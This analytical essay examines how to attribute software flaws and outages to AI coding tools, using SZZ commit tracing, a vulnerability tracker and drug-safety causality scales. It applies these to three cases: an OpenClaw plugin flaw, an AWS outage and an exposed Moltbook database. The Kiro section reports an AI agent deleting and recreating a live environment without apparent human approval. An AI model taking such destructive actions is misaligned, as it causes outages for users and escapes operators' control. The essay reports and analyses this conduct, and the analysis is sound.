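*Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) points out that many older evaluations used limited or unverified data from a few projects. Three papers from 2026 give a better picture. MAS-SZZ, published by Cao and colleagues in April, divides the work among several language-model agents. One agent summarises the cause of the flaw, others choose the line to trace, and another goes back through the history, judging at each commit whether the flaw was already there. In October, Kondo and colleagues tried a much simpler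 approach, giving Claude Code the repository and the fix and asking it to find the cause. D-SZZ, published by Qi and colleagues in November, uses fixed rules about how security fixes work and no language model.

| Test cases | Number | F1, plain SZZ | F1, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ vulnerabilities | 100 | 0.68 | 0.74 (MAS-SZZ) |
| Java vulnerabilities, first set | 69 | 0.57 | 0.58 (MAS-SZZ) |
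| Java vulnerabilities, second set | 100 | 0.13 | 0.38 (MAS-SZZ) |
| Recent C and C++ vulnerabilities from 205 projects | 557 | 0.26 | 0.41 (D-SZZ) |
| Vulnerabilities in tcpdump, a network tool | 101 | 0.29 | 0.52 (D-SZZ) |
| Vulnerabilities in Vim, a text editor | 125 | 0.48 | 0.76 (D-SZZ) |
| Ordinary Java bugs | 79 | 0.39 | 0.77 (Claude Code) |

MAS-SZZ is less of an advance than its scores suggest. It beat plain SZZ, the 2005 algorithm, by only 0.01 on the first Java set, and it beat V-SZZ by 0.03 on the C and C++ set. Cao and colleagues also chose Gemini 3.1 Pro from eight language models using the same data on which they report the results. With GPT-5.1 instead, MAS-SZZ only equals V-SZZ on the C and C++ set and does worse than plain SZZ on the first Java set. The gain on the second Java set is convincing, from an F1 of 0.23 for the best earlier method to 0.38, though 0.38 is still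 poor.

D-SZZ's result on the 557 recent cases is probably the best guide to how well rule-based tracing works across many projects. It found 73 per cent of the introducing commits, but only 29 per cent of the commits it returned were correct. Each fix in this set has exactly one true introducing commit, so D-SZZ found about 405 of them and returned roughly 1,400 commits in total, or 2.5 per fix.

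A variant called R-SZZ raises precision by keeping only the most recent candidate. It was the most precise variant in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), at about 70 per cent, and on the Linux kernel in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), at 59 per cent. This shortcut is dangerous for questions about AI because it always favours the newest code.

Qi and colleagues also tested how well D-SZZ identifies the affected versions of a program. On Vim, its F1 was 0.95 for versions and 0.76 for commits, because a version contains many commits and a wrong commit close to the right one is often in the same version. Good results on affected versions therefore don't show that D-SZZ can reliably identify who wrote the flaw. The official records can't replace tracing either, because for 85 per cent of the recent cases the NVD gave a first affected version earlier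 than the one that Qi and colleagues found by hand. The records for the OpenClaw plugin had the same fault.

Claude Code's score is the most encouraging, although it comes from ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Kondo and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 5, cut off its internet access and removed hints about the cause from the fixes' commit messages. Only 24 of its 1,808 Git commands were `git blame`. It usually read through the list of past commits and opened the ones that looked relevant, much as a person would. A run took 50 seconds on average and cost 17 cents.

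Giving an agent more freedom also helped in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026). A simple agent that could search a folder of candidate commits did at least as well on all four datasets as a version that had to start from SZZ's answers. In one case, it searched for the function name `fsleep` and directly found the commit that introduced the call.

In 22 of the 79 cases, Claude Code disagreed with the reference answer in at least one of three runs. Kondo and colleagues examined these by hand and concluded that Claude Code was wrong in six, the reference answer was wrong in seven, and there was no single right answer in nine. After they corrected four reference answers and dropped 12 cases, Claude Code's F1 rose to 0.938. That figure is probably too high, because they checked reference answers only where Claude Code had disagreed with them, so any wrong answer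 it agreed with still counts as a success. The cases may also be easier than average, because the developers had named the cause in each one.

Language models can do well on such tests by finding the answer in the fix message. One called LLMBisect scored 0.66 on Qi and colleagues' Linux cases, where fix messages often state which commit introduced the flaw and explain how, but between 0.31 and 0.49 on their other three sets.

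### How the Vibe Security Radar works

Georgia Tech's tracker, Vibe Security Radar, combines this kind of tracing with a search for AI signatures. According to its method page, it first loads advisories in bulk from OSV and GitHub's advisory database, and takes links to fixes from the NVD. If an advisory has no link to a fix, the tracker searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.

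The tracker then downloads the project's history, compares the code before and after the fix, and runs an SZZ-style `git blame`. To reduce noise, it does this only for files that a language model classifies as relevant to the flaw. It checks each commit it finds for AI signatures, ignoring bots that only do routine jobs such as updating dependencies. For squashed commits, it tries to recover the original commits through GitHub, according to the tracker's README from Georgia Tech SSLab.

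Blame and signatures alone would link many flaws to AI by coincidence. Suppose a person introduced a flaw, and `git blame` returns two unrelated commits. If 4 per cent of the project's commits have an AI signature, and signatures are spread at random, the chance that at least one of the two has one is about 8 per cent. If half of the commits have a signature, the chance is 75 per cent. In a project that agents mostly wrote, a signature on a blamed commit is therefore weak evidence, and attribution depends almost entirely on the checks that follow.

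The README describes two such checks. A language model first screens each case and discards those in which the AI commits are clearly unrelated to the flaw. The screening has a precision of about 80 per cent, which presumably means that about one in five of the remaining cases is still wrong. Precision doesn't measure how many real cases the screening discards. A language-model agent then investigates the remaining cases, using up to 50 tool calls to search the project's history and answer the question "did AI-authored code help cause this vulnerability?"

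An agent with access to the full history can correct many `git blame` errors. For example, it can see that a blamed commit only renamed a variable, or that the flaw already existed a year earlier. Kondo and colleagues' results suggest that current models are good at this, but their test measured whether models could identify the commit that introduced a bug. The history can't establish whether the AI tool caused the flaw, because it doesn't show what a person would have written instead.

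"Help cause" is also a loose standard. For example, Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard links CVE-2026-3503, a vulnerability in the wolfSSL library's cryptographic code, to the AI agent Devin. An attacker with physical access to the chip running the code can disturb its operation and compromise secret keys. The code does not adequately protect against this interference, but programmers often leave out such protection when they write cryptographic code by hand, too. Devin may well have written the lines, but it is much less clear that the library would have been safer without it.

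The project's pages name different models as the verifier. The method page says that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap Google model, does both the screening and the final check, and warns that it may misjudge borderline cases. The README says that Claude takes over when the main model fails, which is not ideal because Claude Code made most of the suspect commits. The dashboard of 24 March lists GPT-5.4 as the verifier for all ten of its most recent cases. The number of AI tools covered also varies, from "15+" in the README to 40 on the method page and about 50 in Zhao's interview with Infosecurity Magazine.

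Most likely, SSLab kept improving the tracker and did not update every page. That makes the counts harder to interpret, because some of the rise over time could come from a better verifier, unless SSLab re-examined all the older cases each time it changed the model. The README gives no error rate for the final verdicts, and nobody seems to have published an independent audit of them. An audit would be manageable, since three of the D-SZZ researchers traced 783 vulnerabilities by hand, ten times as many as the tracker lists.

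### What the counts amount to

The tracker found about 18 cases in 2025, six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. These add up to the 74 cases The Register reported as of 20 March, so the March figure covers only part of the month. Four days later the total was 78.

The dashboard compares the 78 cases with 46,831 advisories, but only 24 per cent of those advisories had a known fix. The tracker starts from the fix, so it could not have linked the others to AI. The 78 cases are 0.7 per cent of the roughly 11,240 advisories that were traceable. This is a fairer figure than 0.17 per cent of all advisories, but it is still not the rate at which AI causes flaws.

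One reason is the age of the code. An advisory published in 2026 may concern a line from 2012, when no AI tool could have written it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the traceable advisories concerned code written since May 2025, when the tracker's coverage begins. The 78 cases would then be about 7 per cent of the advisories in which a modern agent could have played a part. Nobody has published the real proportion, and this percentage depends heavily on it.

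Even with the right set of advisories, the result would leave out AI code without a signature and flaws that SZZ can't trace. Interpreting it would also require a count of the code that the tools wrote. If AI code accounted for 7 per cent of the flaws, that share would be disproportionately high if the tools had written 2 per cent of the code, but low if they had written 20 per cent.

The count is also out of date. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. A tracker that ran the same checks today would therefore probably find many more cases, even if AI-written code had not changed. Better tracing would cost little. At 17 cents a run, an agent like the one Kondo and colleagues tested could examine all 11,240 traceable advisories for less than $2,000.

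### Is the count a lower bound?

In its README, SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound" because much AI-assisted code leaves no trace. But wrong verdicts inflate the count, so it is a lower bound only if the missed cases outnumber the wrongly included ones.

The tracker's count of 78 cases is almost certainly too low. Even if the final verdicts were no more accurate than the screening, about 62 of the 78 would be right and 16 wrong. The true number would then be below 78 only if the tracker had missed fewer than 16 cases in all of open-source software. That is hard to believe because some tools leave no signature and three-quarters of the advisories have no known fix.

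The lower bound is much less reliable for small groups of cases. The tracker attributed one case each to Aether and Cursor in March, so one mistake could reduce either count to zero. The total of 78 is also not a lower bound on the flaws that would have been avoided if a person had written the code instead, because the tracker doesn't test for that.

SSLab is building models to recognise AI-written code without any metadata. These would find cases that its tracker now misses, but most of the commits flagged by the detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested were false positives. Adding such cases to the same list could further weaken the lower bound, because the count could end up above the true number. It would be better to publish them separately.

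Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases, but he offers little evidence. He points to OpenClaw, which had over 300 advisories and, as he told The Register, "appears to have been heavily vibe-coded", meaning that its developers let AI write much of the code and barely read it. He says the tracker could confirm only about 20 cases because the developers had stripped out most of the AI traces. If AI tools caused all 300 flaws, the tracker missed about 14 out of every 15.

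OpenClaw is an unusual project, though. It makes up more than a quarter of the tracker's cases, and Zhao chose it as an example because so many traces are missing. If AI caused all 300 of its flaws and the tracker missed nothing elsewhere, the total would be 354 (300 plus the 54 cases from other projects), or 4.8 times the 74 confirmed cases. So this one project could account for nearly all of the lower end of the estimate. If AI caused only half of OpenClaw's flaws, the total would be 204, or 2.8 times the confirmed cases. But the tracker surely did miss cases elsewhere, and OpenClaw can't be used to estimate how many flaws come from autocomplete tools that never leave a trace. The true total could be less than five times the confirmed count or well over ten times.

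About 280 OpenClaw advisories remain unconfirmed, and missing signatures may not be the only reason. Some advisories may have no link to a fix, some fixes may only add lines, and people may have written some of the flawed code themselves. SSLab could narrow its estimate considerably by randomly sampling these advisories and recording the step at which each one dropped out.

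## Judging a single case with causality scales from drug safety

Even if an investigator has correctly traced a flaw to a commit with an AI signature, the tool may have copied the flaw from older code or followed a bad instruction. Drug safety specialists face a similar problem when they judge whether a medicine caused one patient's illness. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta et al., 2017) cites a review that found 34 methods for making this judgement. Two of the most common are the Naranjo scale, which adds up points, and the WHO-UMC system, which uses expert judgement to sort cases into categories.

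### The Naranjo scale

Doctors who assess the same case without a fixed method often disagree, and the first methods were too slow for everyday use. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) therefore introduced a short questionnaire, in which "don't know" always scores zero.

| | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do conclusive earlier reports link the drug to this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
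| 2 | Did the event come after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | Could something else have caused the reaction on its own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6 | Did the reaction return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the blood? | +1 | 0 |
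| 8 | Did the reaction get worse with a higher dose, or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9 | Has the patient reacted in a similar way to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10 | Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

The total ranges from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 means "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

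Suppose a patient gets a rash two days after starting an antibiotic. Earlier reports have established that the antibiotic can cause rashes (+1), the rash came after the first dose (+2), it faded when she stopped (+1), and her doctor saw it (+1). But she had a virus that can cause the same rash (−1). The total is 4, or "possible". If a test rules out the virus and the doctor can think of no other cause, question 5 gives +2 instead of −1, and the total becomes 7, or "probable". If she then takes the antibiotic again and the rash returns, the total rises to 9, or "definite". Doctors call giving the drug again a rechallenge, and they seldom do it on purpose because it could harm the patient.

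### The WHO-UMC categories

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden developed the other method. An assessor reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories, without adding up points. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) sets out the categories as follows.

| Category | What it requires |
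|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, disease or other drugs cannot explain the event, the response to stopping the drug makes sense, and the event is a specific, recognised one. If a rechallenge is necessary, its result is satisfactory. |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, disease or other drugs are unlikely explanations, and the response to stopping the drug is reasonable. The assessor needs no rechallenge. |
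| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event. Information about stopping the drug may be missing or unclear. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation. |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining them. |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it. |

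The last two categories separate missing evidence from weak evidence. The Naranjo scale mixes them up, because "don't know" and "no" both score zero on six of its ten questions.

### Whether assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

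A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Naranjo and colleagues had two doctors and four pharmacists grade 63 published cases, first with only the usual definitions of the four categories and then, six weeks later, with the questionnaire. The raters agreed much more when they used the questionnaire. Other groups have had less success with it. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, found the scale awkward for reactions in children and designed a flowchart, the Liverpool tool, to replace it. Mouton and colleagues then compared the Liverpool tool with the WHO-UMC system, and Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, compared ten methods on cases from a Brazilian hospital.

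| Test | Cases | Raters | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 63 | 6 | Category definitions only | 0.21 to 0.37 |
| | | | Naranjo | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, first set | 40 | 7 | Naranjo | 0.45 |
| | | | Liverpool | 0.48 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, second set | 40 | 7 | Naranjo | 0.44 |
| | | | Liverpool | 0.60 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 48 | 4 | WHO-UMC | 0.61 |
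| | | | Liverpool | 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 44 | 4 | Naranjo | 0.20 |
| | | | WHO-UMC | 0.36 |
| | | | Liverpool | 0.29 |

These groups calculated kappa in slightly different ways, so small differences mean little. But both questionnaires did best when their inventors tested them. Naranjo's test cases also came from medical journals, which tend to print well-documented cases, while hospital records have many gaps. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85 per cent of the time. The low figures from Brazil may be partly because three of the raters were pharmacy students.

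In Naranjo's test, raters disagreed most on the question about alternative causes. Pharmacists were more likely than doctors to answer "I do not know". In Mouton and colleagues' study, doctors and pharmacists also answered the equivalent question in the Liverpool tool very differently. This is a problem for using such a scale on code, where the dispute is usually about alternative causes.

### Whether the scores are right

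Assessors can agree with each other and still be wrong. Testing whether a scale gives correct answers requires cases where the true cause is known, and medicine has hardly any. Naranjo and colleagues instead compared their raters with a panel of three experts, all of whom had helped create the scale. According to *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo*, neither the WHO method nor the Naranjo method has been validated.

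The points are hard to defend. Gallagher and colleagues note that nobody has justified the weights or the cut-offs. An answer should count for more the better it separates real reactions from coincidences, but several of these answers hardly separate them. A coincidental heart attack also comes after the patient took the drug, since otherwise nobody would suspect the drug, and a heart scan will confirm it just as well as one the drug caused. So a coincidental heart attack confirmed by a scan scores 3 points in total for timing and objective evidence. Even if another disease fully explains the heart attack, the total is still 2, which rates the drug as a "possible" cause.

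The scale can also fail when the evidence is decisive. A drug cannot have caused a reaction that began before the patient took it, but a "no" on timing subtracts only one point. If the reaction is a known one (+1), improved when the patient stopped the drug (+1), has no other obvious cause (+2) and has objective confirmation (+1), the total is 4, and the drug is again a "possible" cause. The scale can also score clear reactions too low. Gallagher and colleagues included cases of children who developed fever and low white blood cell counts after repeated rounds of chemotherapy. All the assessors considered these definite reactions, but the cases did not score enough points for that rating.

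Mouton and colleagues conclude that a grade expresses the rater's uncertainty rather than a property of the reaction, and that seems the right way to read these scales. Nobody has matched scores on the Naranjo scale to how often the drug turned out to be the cause, so a rating of "probable" doesn't mean a probability above 50 per cent.

### Language models as assessors

The US drug regulator received more than two million reports of suspected side effects in 2025, far more than experts can assess one by one, so researchers have begun to try language models. In October, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) described the most recent attempt, MARCA, in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*. MARCA uses four agents, which run on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. One searches the medical literature, one checks the drug's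 label, one decides whether a doctor can observe the event or only the patient can feel it, and one weighs the clinical evidence. A junior human assessor then reads their output and fills in the Naranjo scores.

Lopez and colleagues tested it on 215 reports, which contained 1,562 pairs of a drug and an event. Its final category matched the experts' in 79.4 per cent of pairs. Earlier single-model systems had reached 63 and 72 per cent, though on different cases. Most pairs were "doubtful" or "possible", so two assessors assigning categories at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.794 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.59.

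Even this result overstates the system's performance. On five of the ten questions, including the one on rechallenge, the experts and MARCA both scored every pair zero because the reports lacked the information. One report supplied 371 of the pairs. The junior assessor who drafted the experts' reference scores apparently also scored the agents' output, and people tend to agree with themselves. On the question about alternative causes, kappa was only 0.27. MARCA's score on that question was lower than the experts' for 205 pairs and higher for 23, so it was more likely to attribute the event to something other than the drug, but the test can't show who was right.

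The experts graded 867 pairs as doubtful, 685 as possible, ten as probable and none as definite. The share of events attributed to drugs is therefore 44 per cent if "possible" counts as caused by the drug, and 0.6 per cent if it doesn't. A tracker of AI-linked vulnerabilities has to make a similar decision about which grades count as caused by AI.

Software researchers could build a set of test cases with known answers, which medicine lacks. They could have people and AI tools write parts of the same project, keep complete logs, and then ask assessors who see only the Git history which flaws came from the tools. Comparing the assessors' answers with the logs would show how often a tracker like Vibe Security Radar is right about authorship.

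### The same questions for code

Nobody seems to have published a causality scale for AI-written code. The version below is an untested illustration that keeps the order and point values of the Naranjo scale's questions.

| | Question about the code | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do conclusive earlier reports show that this tool writes this flaw? | Partly. Most reports are lists of cases, and they may concern an older model. |
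| 2 | Did the flaw first appear in a change that the tool worked on? | Well. Git gives the order of events exactly, unless someone copied the code in from elsewhere. |
| 3 | Did the flaw disappear when developers removed or corrected the tool's work? | Badly. The answer is nearly always yes. |
| 4 | Does the tool write the flaw again when it gets the same task? | Very well. Repeating the task harms nobody. |
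| 5 | Could something else have produced the flaw on its own? | Well, but people will disagree about the answer. |
| 6 | Does the flaw also appear when someone does the task without the tool? | Fairly well. A person or another tool takes the place of the placebo. |
| 7 | Does a log show that the tool wrote these particular lines? | Only loosely. Code has no toxic dose, so this asks for direct proof of exposure instead. |
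| 8 | Does the flaw get worse the more the tool does? | No good equivalent for a single flaw. |
| 9 | Has this project had a similar flaw from this or a similar tool before? | Badly. A careless team would have the same history. |
| 10 | Has someone demonstrated the flaw, for example with a test? | Easily, but the test doesn't show who caused the flaw. |

Naranjo's cut-offs don't work for this version. A tracker lists a case because it found an AI signature on the commit that introduced the flaw (+2) and a fix that removed the flaw (+1), and somebody has usually confirmed the flaw (+1). So nearly every listed case starts with 4 points, at the top of "possible", and a single earlier report would make it "probable". Whether the flaw would have existed if a person had written the code (question 6) is the main question for most readers, but it can move the total by only one point in either direction.

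Question 5 covers several things that people blame instead of the tool, some of which are clearer alternative causes than others. If the flawed lines already existed in another project and the tool only copied them, the original author is a true alternative cause. A prompt that told the tool to switch off a security check is also one, since any competent programmer who followed it would have produced the same flaw. Flawed surrounding code is harder to classify. If the tool called an old, unsafe function, the flaw may depend on both the function and the call, as in the upload form example above.

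Missing review and excessive permissions should not count as alternative causes, because Naranjo's question covers only causes that could have done the harm on their own. Missing review can let an existing flaw through, and excessive permissions can make it possible to delete a database, but neither does the harm by itself. They are additional causes, and the harm may have required all of them.

### The OpenClaw plugin

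CVE-2026-22171, the path traversal flaw in OpenClaw's Feishu plugin, scores 4 points. The flaw entered OpenClaw in a commit that names Claude as co-author (+2), it disappeared when the developers replaced the media key with a random identifier (+1), and the test in the fix demonstrates it (+1). Most of the other answers are unknown. The person who later wrote the same bug was working from the flawed version, so that episode can't be used to answer question 6.

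Checking the plugin's repository could change the score a lot. If the two lines were already there before anyone used Claude, the answer on timing becomes "no" (−1) and the answer on alternative causes "yes" (−1), which lowers the total to 0, or "doubtful". If a session log showed instead that Claude wrote the lines from scratch and that nothing in the prompt called for them, questions 5 and 7 would add three points, for a total of 7, or "probable". Reproducing the flaw by repeating the task would raise the total to 9, or "definite". The flaw could be rated "definite" even if most programmers would have made the same mistake.

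### The Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. In mid-December, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that the agent decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees added that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that nobody had asked a second person to approve the changes, though engineers normally would.

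In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It had told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless someone changes the default. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. According to Amazon's statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, it was limited to one of two regions in mainland China.

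The two accounts disagree less than the headlines suggest. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't mention the reported deletion. The employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, which is compatible with Amazon's claim that this engineer's permissions were too broad. If both accounts are accurate, it is easy to work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

| What Kiro does | What the engineer's role allows | Likely result |
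|---|---|---|
| Deletes the environment | Deletion | Outage |
| Tries to delete the environment | No deletion | No outage |
| Makes a smaller repair | Deletion | No outage |

The outage needed both the agent's action and the permission error, so both were necessary causes. Amazon has a good argument that the permissions were one cause, but that is not evidence that the agent wasn't another. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same mistake but points out that an AI agent made it in this case, so that possibility doesn't rule out the agent as a cause either.

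The agent's involvement was a coincidence in the drug safety sense only if the engineer, working alone on the same problem, would also have deleted the environment and caused the outage. The engineer might have done so. Amazon reviewed the outage internally and should be able to judge, but it has not published the review. It also hasn't explained whether the engineer approved the deletion or had switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation. If the engineer saw the request and approved it, that approval was a third necessary cause, and "user error" would be a much better description. However, one senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work without intervening, which suggests that nobody approved the deletion.

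After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is sensible whoever was at fault, because review limits the damage from both people and agents. A company can choose to fix the cause that is easiest to control even when there were other causes.

The adapted scale gives +2 because the outage followed the agent's action and +1 because Amazon confirms that the outage happened. The other scores depend on whose account is used. The newspaper's sources would probably say that nothing else could have caused the outage on its own (+2), and they also described an earlier outage that involved another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer (+1). That gives a total of 6, or "probable". Amazon would presumably name the permissions as an alternative cause (−1) and dispute the earlier case (0). That gives a total of 2, which still makes the tool a "possible" cause, although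 Amazon's public position is that AI did not cause the outage.

The earlier outage is too uncertain to count. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore disputes where it happened but hasn't shown that AI played no part. A similar disagreement followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The reference may have been deleted to protect the company's products, or because whoever checked the draft found it was wrong.

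The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents barely reflects the dispute. Its entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, classifies the case as an "AI Incident" because of a "malfunction directly causing operational harm" and mentions Amazon's explanation in half a sentence. The entry is labelled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

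The entry also makes at least two claims that go beyond the newspaper report. It describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the sources said engineers had allowed them, and it links Kiro to both outages, although three employees named Q Developer as the tool in the earlier one. The label "AI Incident" is defensible if it only means that an AI system contributed to the harm. "Malfunction" is a stronger claim, since an agent that deletes something it has permission to delete may be working as designed even when its decision is terrible. Anyone who uses the monitor to count harms caused by AI should check the original reports.

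### The Moltbook database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. Its pages contained a key to its database, which runs on a hosting service called Supabase. *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), by the security company Wiz, explains that publishing this key is normal, and that it is safe if the developer has set up Row Level Security, rules that decide which rows of the database each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. According to Fortune (2026), anyone with the key could read and change almost everything, including private messages, tens of thousands of email addresses and about 1.5 million access tokens for agents.

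The evidence of AI involvement is unusually direct, because Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. In a report carried by CTech, Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak called the flaw a classic byproduct of vibe coding and said Moltbook fixed it after Wiz got in touch. According to Neowin, Wiz's researchers had confirmed the flaw by querying the database directly. The case therefore gets four points: two for timing, one for the fix and one for confirmation.

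However, Schlicht's statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is about code and Row Level Security is a database setting. An AI tool may have created the tables without the rules, but Schlicht could also have created the tables himself on Supabase's website without writing any code. He also didn't name the tool in that statement, and without a name, nobody can repeat the task with the same tool or check whether it has made this mistake before.

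Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. This is relevant to question 1 but not conclusive, because the applications may come from many different tools and Nagli gave no figure for hand-written applications on Supabase. Beginners who write their own code also forget security settings. If they forget them just as often, the same people would have had the same exposure without AI, provided they had managed to build the site at all. Schlicht might not have built Moltbook by hand, in which case the tool was a cause of the exposure in the weak sense that it was a cause of everything on the site.

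### Comparing the three cases

| Question | OpenClaw plugin | Kiro outage | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | Unknown (0) | Unknown (0) | Suggestive only (0) |
| 2. Timing | Yes (+2) | Yes (+2) | Yes (+2) |
| 3. Removal | Yes (+1) | Unknown (0) | Yes (+1) |
| 4. Repetition | Unknown (0) | Unknown (0) | Unknown (0) |
| 5. Alternative causes | Unknown (0) | Disputed (0) | Unknown (0) |
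| 6. Same task without the tool | Unknown (0) | Unknown (0) | Unknown (0) |
| 7. Log of the tool's work | Unknown (0) | Not public (0) | Unknown (0) |
| 8. Dose | No equivalent (0) | No equivalent (0) | No equivalent (0) |
| 9. Earlier case in the same project | Unknown (0) | Disputed (0) | Unknown (0) |
| 10. Confirmation | Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) |
| Total | 4, possible | 3, possible | 4, possible |

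The totals are almost useless. Three very different cases fall in the same category, and Kiro scores lowest even though the evidence that the tool itself did the damage is probably strongest in that case. The individual answers are much more informative, and a tracker that published them would let readers see which facts are missing.

The WHO-UMC categories work a little better. The OpenClaw flaw is "conditional" because an investigator can still look for the two lines in the plugin's older history. Kiro's action was a "probable" cause of the outage if the newspaper's sources are right, although outsiders can't assess whether an engineer would have done the same. For Moltbook, an AI tool is a "possible" cause of the exposure, but any particular tool's role is "unassessable" unless Schlicht or someone else with access to the project's records identifies the tool.

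## Regenerating the code to test the counterfactual

In the OpenClaw plugin, Kiro outage and Moltbook cases, nobody seems to have checked whether the tool would make the same mistake again. Such a rechallenge is safe and easy to repeat with code. An investigator can restore the project to its state before the commit that introduced the flaw, give the tool the same task many times and count how often the flaw returns.

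The investigator needs to measure how often the flaw appears with the tool and how often it appears when a person or another tool does the task. Measuring the first rate requires repeated runs, because language models generate text partly at random and the same prompt can produce safe code once and flawed code the next time. The comparison is needed because even a flaw that appears in every run may not be due to the tool, since people might also write it every time.

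### The protocol

For the OpenClaw plugin, the test would have six steps:

1. Restore OpenClaw to the commit before 5 February 2026, when the flaw entered. Delete all later history and any installed copy of the finished program, and cut off the internet. If Claude originally worked from the plugin's own repository, supply that too, as it was then.
2. Use the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same version of Claude Code with the same settings.
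3. Give it the original prompt, without adding anything about security.
4. Run the task a fixed number of times, say 50, each time from a fresh copy. Do not count the original commit as one of the runs.
5. Test every result automatically. Check first that the plugin can download a file, then send it the media key `a/../../../../pwned.txt` and see whether a file appears outside the temporary folder. Whoever judges unclear results should not know who or what wrote the code.
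6. Have people, or another tool, do the same task from the same starting point, and test their code in the same way.

Regeneration has to start from the exact version of the code that the AI was given. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), an agent found a flaw in one version of the Mongoose networking library but missed it in the neighbouring version, which differed only by a small refactoring. That agent was looking for flaws rather than writing code, but the result is a good reason not to use whichever old version is easiest to build.

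The model's name is not enough to identify the tool either. The security company Endor Labs ran Claude Fable 5 on the same tasks in two coding programs. According to *Claude Fable 5 take two* (2026), the model wrote working and secure code for 29 per cent of the tasks in Cursor and 19 per cent in Claude Code.

A single attack can miss a flaw that a slightly different attack would expose. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair vulnerabilities. The agents appeared to succeed 1.83 times as often when their repairs were checked against only one known attack as when the checks also included further attacks and tests of normal behaviour. A test written for one particular fix can also be too strict and reject other fixes that are just as safe.

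Some runs will produce code that doesn't work. OpenClaw's developers probably wouldn't have merged such code, so the most relevant rate is the share of working results that contain the flaw. The investigator should still report how many runs failed, because a tool that completes only the easy runs could look safer than it is.

### From two rates to a probability

The probability of causation, PC, is the chance that a flaw the tool wrote would not have existed without the tool. Let p1 be the share of flawed results with the tool and p0 the share in the comparison. Then, under two assumptions:

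PC = (p1 − p0) ÷ p1

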